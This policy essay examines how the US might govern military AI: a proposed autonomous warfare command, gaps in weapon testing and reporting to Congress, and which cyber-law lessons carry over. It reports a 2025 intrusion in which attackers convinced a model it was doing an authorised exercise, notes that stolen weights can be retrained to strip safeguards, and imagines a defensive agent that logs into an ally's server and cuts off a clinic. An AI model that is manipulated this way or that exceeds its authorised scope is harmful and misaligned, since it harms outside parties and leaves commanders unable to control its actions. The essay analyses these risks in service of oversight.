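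### The case for one command

The strongest reason for a single command is that the existing effort is scattered. Each service has bought its own drones, often with its own software and radios, and the equipment has been slow to reach troops. Congressional staff learned from Replicator, an earlier Pentagon effort to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, that buying the hardware was only part of the job. One official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the question was how to train forces with these systems and deliver them to commanders "in a coherent way".

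In *Wicker Helping Military Embrace 21st Century Warfare*, the committee's chairman, Wicker, presents the command as a way to keep pace with robots that already clear mines and strike targets. One headquarters could make the services' drones work together and test a system once under agreed conditions, so that the Army and the Marines would not each have to discover the same fault. Common testing would also let lawyers compare an autonomous weapon's error rate with that of others tested the same way.

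Hegseth's June memo weakens part of the argument for AUTOWARCOM, because one manager already sets standards, oversees tests and directs drone budgets across the services. Unlike the manager, the command would have trained units, careers for their members, and a four-star officer to argue for them when the services divide up money. Whether these additions justify another headquarters depends on how well the manager's office works, and that office was only three months old when Hegseth announced the command.

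### The case against

The Air & Space Forces Association's *Letter on Robotic and Autonomous Command NDAA Provision* (2026) argues that section 917 would slow progress on drones. The association, which promotes the interests of the Air Force and Space Force, wants the people who design crewed aircraft to design the drones that fly beside them, and it makes the same case for submarines and armoured vehicles. The letter also quotes David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, who thinks a command built around a technology would separate drones from the commanders "responsible for the outcome of the fight".

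Section 917 normally leaves those commanders in charge, which weakens Deptula's objection. The point about design is harder to answer. The June memo confines the drone manager to smaller unmanned aircraft and excludes major programmes, but section 917 covers unmanned aircraft of every size. One body could therefore set the standards for a large drone while another designs the fighter it has to fly with in formation. The association has an interest in this, because the Air Force would lose influence over such programmes, but its argument does not depend on that interest.

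Other critics worry about bureaucracy. In December 2025 the Pentagon was considering plans to cut its combatant commands from eleven to eight, and Hegseth wants fewer four-star generals. Justin Logan of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Responsible Statecraft that the command would act as "a sales team" for robots. Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, expects the command to be hard to abolish once people have a stake in it. The "temporary" dual-hat has lasted for years, which gives his warning some support.

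A more specific danger is that one body would buy weapons, test them and sometimes direct their use. Section 917 makes the commander the main authority for operational testing, which checks whether a system works in realistic conditions. The commander would decide whether a robotic weapon is effective and suitable, choose the test ranges and issue the reports. The services also test their own weapons, but through agencies separate from the offices that buy them. Under section 917, one subordinate headquarters would write the requirements for robotic systems, train troops to use them and exercise special testing powers over purchases.

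The one outside check is the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a civilian official who reports to both the defense secretary and Congress. The director would keep oversight of programmes on the office's list, which consists mainly of large or especially important ones. Many of the cheap systems the command could buy under a $20 million contract would probably not be on the list.

Project Agincourt's leaders have also chosen a measure of success that puts pressure on testers. In an October open letter, they promised to push buying decisions and money to frontline units, and to judge the work by how fast a battlefield problem gets a solution that can be produced at scale. They added that "urgency does not excuse imprecision", according to *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). But a tester who finds a fault worsens the main measure,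 and there is no matching measure for faults caught.

### Who would review the weapons and report failures

Every weapon the command bought would still need a legal review, and Directive 3000.09 would require senior officials to approve many of the autonomous ones. Section 917 does not assign the legal review to anyone. Pentagon rules give the task to the military departments, which makes sense when a department buys the weapon but leaves a gap when a combatant command buys its own.

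Hegseth's June memo offers a partial model. The General Counsel, the Pentagon's chief civilian lawyer, must approve the drone manager's choice of lawyers and supervises their work. The manager therefore cannot pick a lenient reviewer or punish a strict one without the General Counsel's knowledge. The General Counsel still works for Hegseth, who set the deadline, but this arrangement is better than having a commander's own staff lawyers approve the commander's purchases.

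The June memo puts more strain on the senior review, which the under secretary for acquisition takes part in before a weapon is fielded. On drone programmes, the manager now takes precedence over the under secretary, and Hegseth has told the under secretary to support the manager's buying. The under secretary can still refuse to approve a weapon, but would be refusing an official whom Hegseth has ranked higher on drones.

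Congress could learn of failures late or not at all. Section 917 would require the defense secretary to report on the command within 180 days of the act and then every year for five years. The reports would assess how well the command tests weapons, but the section does not require notice when a drone hits the wrong target. The June memo limits the other ways Congress could find out. The manager leads all dealings with Congress on how the Pentagon develops, buys and fields these systems, and other officials must consult the manager before discussing them with lawmakers. The manager also decides, after consulting the Pentagon's intelligence chief, which information about the systems is secret.

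Proposals in both chambers' June drafts would fill some of these gaps. The Senate committee wanted a review process for autonomous weapons and AI, with rules on human judgement, testing and prohibited uses, and one central record of incidents. The House committee wanted a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the magazine that the House programme was meant to make Pentagon leaders legally responsible for telling Congress when a model operates outside the law. A House amendment would also extend Pentagon policy to software that recommends targets, which Directive 3000.09 does not cover.

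Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said at a conference in June that he understood why officers want lawmakers to leave them alone. But after 36 years in the military, he now thinks Congress has to write some of the rules into law, and he advised against relying on "an individual policy in the Pentagon".

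## Which cyber lessons carry over to military AI

If Congress wrote rules for military AI, it could build on existing law. It already requires notice of sensitive cyber operations within 48 hours and a written presidential finding for covert action. Both rules apply to an operation, which has a plan, a target and an officer who asks for permission. But many of the choices that determine how an AI system behaves come earlier, when engineers train it, or later, when staff find new uses for it. Some cyber lessons still apply to military AI, while others need changes or fail.

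### Choices made before any operation

In a cyber operation, approval from outside the unit is useful up to the moment of attack, because officials can still change the target or cancel the mission. Military AI also needs outside review, but much earlier, because officials who first see a model when they buy it cannot easily change what it has learned. According to the Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, engineers put values into an algorithm when they choose its initial weights and the outcomes it should prioritise. Lawyers who know little about the technology are badly placed to test those choices.

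Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former deputy legal adviser at the National Security Council, wants lawyers to meet developers before the developers start building. In a podcast interview, *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025), she doubted that this happens, partly because agencies buy so many tools from private companies. The lawyers are then left on "cleanup duty".

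Cyber lawyers' habit of asking operators what each part of a tool does does not carry over to AI, because even the engineers who trained a neural network generally cannot explain why it picked one target over another. Deeks points out that an explanation the system generates may be made up. Lawyers reviewing AI therefore depend on tests run in conditions close to actual use.

Cyber Command's reliance on the NSA showed that whoever supplies a command's tools has leverage over it. That lesson carries over to military AI, where private companies build the frontier models, but the remedy is different. Cyber Command could slowly train its own people and build its own tools. Few governments could do the same with frontier models, so most have to set conditions in contracts and test what they receive.

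Johansen and Kruck (2025) argue in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation* that strict control weakens the expertise a state wants from companies, while loose control lets companies develop or sell things the state does not want. They trace American policy on autonomous weapons through cooperation with companies, soft regulation, attempts to build expertise inside the government, and hard regulation. They expect no approach to last because each leaves policymakers dissatisfied. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic fits this pattern, since officials insisted on control and gave up a supplier whose model they were already using.

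### Models that change, spread and leak

A cyber weapon usually has one job, but people use the Pentagon's AI platform, GenAI.mil, for many different tasks. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the platform has reached 1.5 million users. A commander therefore learns little from a model's general approval. A useful approval specifies the task, the data and the conditions, much like the checklist that Buchan suggests for an armed vehicle. Safeguards also have to vary with the use. Mieke Eoyang, a former Pentagon cyber policy official, argues in Defense One's *Military AI needs guardrails* that a block on helping users to kill makes no sense in a combat system, but she wants an alarm when, for example, someone on a military network asks for help with ransomware.

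The Tallinn Manual's rule on repeat legal reviews also applies to military AI, but a change to an AI system can be harder to notice. A supplier may update a model, or a unit may connect it to new tools without altering the model. In the Lieber Institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* (2025), two Dutch officers, Eric Pouw and Peter Pijpers, question whether Article 36 reviews are adequate for systems that may act differently after the review. They consider this a problem with AI itself, whether it guides a drone or searches a network for flaws. If they are right, cyber law has no ready solution that military AI could adopt.

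Cyber tools and AI models differ more sharply once they are stolen. The theft of EternalBlue showed that governments should guard their tools and, if one is stolen, warn the software maker so that it can fix the flaw. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, also need guarding, because anyone who copies them and has enough computing power can run the model. But nobody can patch a copy on a thief's computers, and the thief can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Warnings would also have to work differently. The company usually holds the weights, so it would have to tell the government, which would then have to warn everyone the stolen model might be used against. Newer models will eventually overtake a stolen one, but until then the thief can use it to look for flaws in other people's software.

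### When an agent acts faster than its commander

The United States delegated authority over cyberattacks because approval took too long, but a person still gave each order. An AI agent, which carries out a task in many steps on its own, may finish before anyone can object. Burak Oktenli, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, describes this as an "authority gap" between the authority a commander holds and what an autonomous system does in the seconds before anyone can intervene.

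Oktenli's main example is an intrusion that a leading AI developer disclosed in November 2025. Attackers linked to a state persuaded a model that it was running an authorised defensive exercise. The model then did most of the work of breaking into roughly thirty organisations, and humans stepped in at only a handful of points. He draws three conclusions:

- If a system acts by default while a person merely watches, anything it finishes before that person can react happened without authority.
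- Harm can arise from a sequence of steps that each look permissible, so a check on single steps will miss it.
- An enemy who controls what a model reads may talk it out of its own restraint.

Delegating authority in advance therefore carries over to military AI, because there is no time to approve each action. Defensive agents show what that delegation would have to cover. The US Army is close to using them. DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that the Army has "mapped out" a Cyber Protection Team, a unit that defends military networks, made up entirely of agents. TechRadar's *US Army’s AI agents are learning real cyber jobs* reports that the agents work under supervision and that commanders decide which risks machines may handle. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, said that the command constantly refines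 this oversight (Ceder 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*). The military also wants agents for attack, according to documents described in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle 2026).

Suppose an AI agent defends a supply network on an American base, with orders to stop intrusions. One night it finds malware sending files to a server owned by a small hosting company in an allied country. The company doesn't know that hackers have hijacked the server. The malware contains the hackers' password, and the agent uses it to log in, delete the stolen files and shut down the program that controls the malware. The shutdown also cuts off the company's customers, including a clinic that loses its booking system. All this takes less than two minutes, and the officer on duty reads about it afterwards.

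The Pentagon's doctrine for cyberspace operations, *JP 3-12*, limits the commander's authority to the defended network. Under its 2018 edition, which the military replaced in 2022, a standing order authorised defence inside the network, such as isolating infected machines or rerouting traffic. Acting on someone else's system without the owner's permission was a "response action" and required a separate, properly coordinated order. The standing order therefore covered the agent's actions only up to the login.

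The commander might have wider authority. According to the Congressional Research Service, a 2018 statute lets the military act in foreign cyberspace against an active and systematic campaign of attacks on the United States. The defense secretary may have delegated that power, but someone would first have had to conclude that the hackers were part of such a campaign, and nobody did. Doctrine also classifies a mission by the intent of whoever ordered it. This commander intended only to defend the base's own network, so the records could describe the mission as internal defense even though the agent had entered a foreign company's server.

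### What the lawyer reviewed and who reports it

The military is unlikely to class a program that defends a supply network as a weapon, so a lawyer may never have reviewed the agent as one. If a lawyer did review it, the file probably described a tool for finding and removing malware on the base's own machines, and the lawyer would have judged it on that basis. Directive 3000.09 exempts the agent from senior review. There was no operational review either, because that begins when someone submits a plan.

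In wartime, it would also matter whether the shutdown was an "attack" under the law of war. Pouw and Pijpers imagine two states that use the same AI-driven malware against a common enemy. The malware chooses and disables military systems by itself, and the effects spread to civilian systems with severe consequences. State A considers this an attack and must therefore verify targets and weigh the expected harm to civilians. State B reads the treaty differently and believes those rules do not apply. Pouw and Pijpers warn that states could design operations to stay just under the threshold. They also note that the duty to take precautions falls on "those who plan and decide upon an attack". In the clinic example, the officers planned a defence, and nobody decided to disable the booking system.

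Congress might not hear of the intrusion either. Section 395 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code requires notice within 48 hours for both offensive and defensive operations, but only if they are "intended to achieve a cyber effect" against a country or a foreign terrorist organisation. A hosting company is neither, and no officer intended to affect it. The defense secretary can add cases that planners did not rate as risky, but those cases must still meet the condition about intent. If the hackers worked for a foreign state, officials could argue that the agent had acted against that country, which would bring the case closer to the statute. But they would first have to identify the hackers, and 48 hours may not be enough.

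Section 396 requires notice when the military uses an approved cyber weapon, so it would not apply to an agent that nobody had approved as one. A weaker review before the event therefore reduces what the law requires afterwards. The incident might appear in a quarterly briefing if the unit reported it up the chain of command. Otherwise the first complaint could come from the hosting company or the allied government.

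Under the June 2026 memorandum, the commander would be accountable for the agent, but that does not show whether the fault lay in the orders, the supplier's training of the agent or the decision to give it access to the open internet. To find out, an investigator would need a full log of the agent's actions, and no rule in the example guarantees that one exists.

### Limits in the software and a minimum of human time

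Oktenli wants to make it impossible for the system to act without the commander's authority. A mechanism outside the AI model, preferably anchored in hardware the model does not control, would check whether the system may act. Before a high-stakes step, the system would wait a set period for authorisation and abort if none arrived. The agent's freedom would depend on what it touched, so it might collect data alone but need a person's approval for anything irreversible. In the example, a gateway that blocked logins to outside machines would have stopped the agent, even if the hackers had planted the password to lure it into an ally's server.

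Annett (2026) argues in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* that legal and policy limits work better when built into a system's design than when applied through occasional outside review.

The best objection is that law is hard to turn into code. Deeks describes an experiment in which 52 programmers, in three groups, wrote software to apply a speed limit to the same driving data. One group followed the letter of the law, another its intent, and the third worked from detailed specifications. Their programs issued very different numbers of tickets because the programmers had to decide, for example, whether a few seconds of speeding counted and whether the weather mattered. The rule against excessive civilian harm leaves far more to interpretation than a speed limit does.

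A ban on logging in to machines outside an approved list avoids most of that difficulty, but someone has to decide which machines belong on the list. The Pentagon relies on commercial internet providers and cloud services over which it has no direct authority, so the edge of its own network is not always clear. Hackers who learn that the agent stops at the edge can also work from just outside it. A badly drawn list would look normal from inside the system, so built-in limits add to the need for outside review.

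Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed in April 2026 that Congress guarantee a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not apply to defensive systems that must react at once. The group also wants AI systems to meet standards for robustness, oversight and explanation before the Pentagon awards a contract. A standard document would record each system's training data, known failures and suitable uses.

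Five seconds is rarely enough time to check a target. The group itself argues that time pressure turns supervision into rubber-stamping, as reportedly happened with Lavender. A minimum would still make human decisions the default and force commanders to justify exceptions. The certificate seems more valuable because officials would see it while they can still refuse to buy. The five-second rule would not have applied to the network agent, which used no lethal force, but a certificate might have disclosed that in tests the agent used passwords it had found.

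### Presidential approval for high-risk AI

Deeks (2023), in *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?*, proposes that Congress require the president to personally approve the riskiest AI tools. The law would cover AI that poses a significant risk of loss of life, or whose exposure could foreseeably do serious damage to diplomatic or military relations. Before an agency used such a tool, the president would sign an "AI Determination" describing the tool, naming the agencies allowed to use it, and concluding that its use is necessary, lawful and worth the risk. The president would notify certain congressional committees soon afterwards and keep them informed of significant failures and changes. If presidential approval proved too slow, cabinet members could sign instead.

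Her 2025 book, *The Double Black Box*, develops the idea. The outer box is the secrecy of national security decisions, and the inner box is an AI system that even its makers cannot fully understand. According to a review by Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, the book also proposes a ban on AI in the command of nuclear weapons and a joint congressional committee on AI (Patel, 2025, *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*).

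This proposal addresses an important weakness in the cyber rules, because approval would cover the tool for as long as agencies used it. If the network agent had needed a determination, the duty to report significant failures would have brought the intrusion to Congress, whether or not anyone intended it. But to list the agent, officials would have had to foresee that a defensive program might damage relations with an ally, and they might easily have left it off.

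The strongest objection to Deeks's law is that presidents can sign broad documents. Trump's 2018 finding reportedly let the CIA choose many cyberattacks for itself, and Canada's ministers approved classes of activity so wide that almost anything could fit. A determination that covered "defensive agents on military networks" would satisfy the law but tell Congress little. Deeks expects the requirement to create a group of lawyers from several agencies who would review each draft, as happens with covert action. Martin Lederman, a law professor at Georgetown, doubts that such lawyers can still do this. According to the Virginia Law Weekly's *Panel Discusses Professor Deeks’s New Book, The Double Black Box*, he said at the panel that intelligence staff now have to give the president what he wants or lose their jobs. Lederman also questioned whether AI, if it is generally accurate, differs in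 kind from the secret techniques agencies already use.

Deeks emphasizes domestic law because she expects little from treaties. In *National Security AI and the Hurdles to International Regulation* (Deeks, 2023), she predicts that small groups of like-minded states will develop AI according to their own values and respond to their rivals' misuse of it with tools such as sanctions and criminal prosecution. Governments responded to the NotPetya cyberattack in this way, but no one has stood trial for it.

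### Notice modelled on cyber weapons

Congress could set a weaker requirement than presidential approval. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, Deeks suggests that if lawmakers cannot agree on a full statute, they should at least require reports on national security AI. She lists the cyber notices as one possible model. Under an AI version of section 396, the defence committees would receive notice of legal reviews and of each use of a system.

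Patel's objection is the best one: such notices assume separate actions that officials can identify, whereas an AI system that supports a command post may run continuously. Notice of each use would overwhelm the committees, and notice of only the first would not inform them about later uses. She also asks whether members of Congress and their staff could evaluate the technical material.

Her objection rules out copying the cyber rule, but not requiring prompt notice. Congress could tie the duty to events that people can recognise: a system acts outside its approved limits, a unit gives it a new kind of mission, or a supplier replaces the underlying model. The network agent would have met the first condition, whatever its commander had intended. The committees would receive fewer notices than if they heard of every use, and each would give them a reason to ask questions.

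Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who interviewed Deeks, asked what Congress gains if officials can only say that they do not know why a system chose a target. Deeks conceded that oversight probably cannot open the inner black box directly. But officials who expect to be asked have a reason to choose systems that can offer some explanation, and Congress can withhold money until a system's accuracy improves.

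### Cyber Command or a state project

Some proposals concern who should be in charge of military AI. Edward Timperlake, who objected in 2009 to putting intelligence agencies in command of all things cyber, now wants to put AI under Cyber Command. Timperlake (2026), in *Organizing for War-Winning AI*, compares the merger to the Manhattan Project, which put physicists and military engineers under one general. The merger would need no new four-star post, and he thinks the combined command could check the quality of the information that AI supplies in combat. According to Waterman (2025), in *Pentagon Needs a Digital Command*, a think tank founded by former Google head Eric Schmidt proposes a broader Digital Command that would replace Cyber Command and also take over electronic warfare and influence operations.

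Both plans would enlarge a post that critics already consider too big for one person, and its holder would have to judge even more of the tools that the command is eager to use. Much of the armed forces' use of AI, from supply to personnel records, has little to do with attacking or defending networks. Cyber Command has good reason to run the AI it needs for its own operations, but that doesn't justify putting it in charge of AI for the rest of the armed forces.

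A government could instead train frontier models itself. Johansen and Kruck say that building central capacity inside the state gives officials the most control, because they no longer need the companies. No supplier could refuse a mission or withdraw a service, and the government could guard the weights as it guards other secret weapons. However, it would lose the companies' expertise. Unit 8200 built its own model after OpenAI turned it down, but a model that transcribes and searches intercepted calls is a much smaller project than one that competes with the best commercial systems.

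A more serious worry is that a state project could serve a few leaders. At the panel on Deeks's book, Rozenshtein described how AI might concentrate power in a president even without a state project. It could greatly increase the government's capacity to enforce its will, let the president act before Congress or the courts could react, and monitor whether officials follow the president's priorities. Today some of that would require companies to cooperate, and their staff can object, as Google's did over Project Maven. Patel doubts that companies will restrain the government while they are pressing it to adopt AI, and Deeks has also grown more pessimistic about them. Even so, a state project that replaced the companies would remove a weak check without replacing it, unless the law created another.

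Congress could require several agencies to consent before anyone changed the model's instructions, and give outside inspectors direct access to its logs. Canada's reviewers found that searching an agency's systems could turn up evidence that contradicted what the agency had told them. Without such access, inspectors would have to rely on what the project's staff told them about whom the model served.

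### Why institutions decide whether automation works

In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay, 2023), Jon Lindsay, a scholar of military technology, argues that moving AI between organisations matters less than whether those organisations have good data and human judgement about what to predict and how to use the answer. He argues that modern AI makes prediction easier, which makes data and judgement more valuable. Companies have both because they work within stable institutions, with shared technical standards, enforceable contracts and measurable goals. War disrupts records, changes quickly and divides people over their aims. Lindsay therefore expects automation to work best where armed forces most resemble civilian offices, as in logistics and administration, and to make armed forces more dependent on skilled people.

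He draws on David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned in the 1980s from an advisory panel on Ronald Reagan's missile defence programme. Parnas objected that nobody could test the software under realistic conditions before the war it was built for, and that there would be no time to repair it during a battle lasting 30 to 90 minutes. Programmers had flown out to Navy ships to fix software in service, but a fully automated defence would not allow that.

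Some of Lindsay's argument is now out of date. He wrote that war at machine speed would always be ten years away, and two years later a model carried out most of an intrusion against some thirty organisations. But his theory helps to explain why cyber operations were automated first. Networks run on shared standards, record what happens on them and show at once whether a login has worked, so they supply much of the data that automation needs, but not the judgement needed to decide whether to shut down a server that a clinic uses.

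Lindsay's argument also fits the case of Lavender, where officers under pressure to produce targets lowered the threshold, and Lim's warning about Chinese planning software that relies on reports from frightened officers. A better model would not correct either problem. If Lindsay is right, Army Cyber Command will need more staff as it adds agents, to maintain their data, revise their limits and read their logs. A budget that replaced a soldier with each new agent would cut the staff most likely to notice that an agent had left its network.
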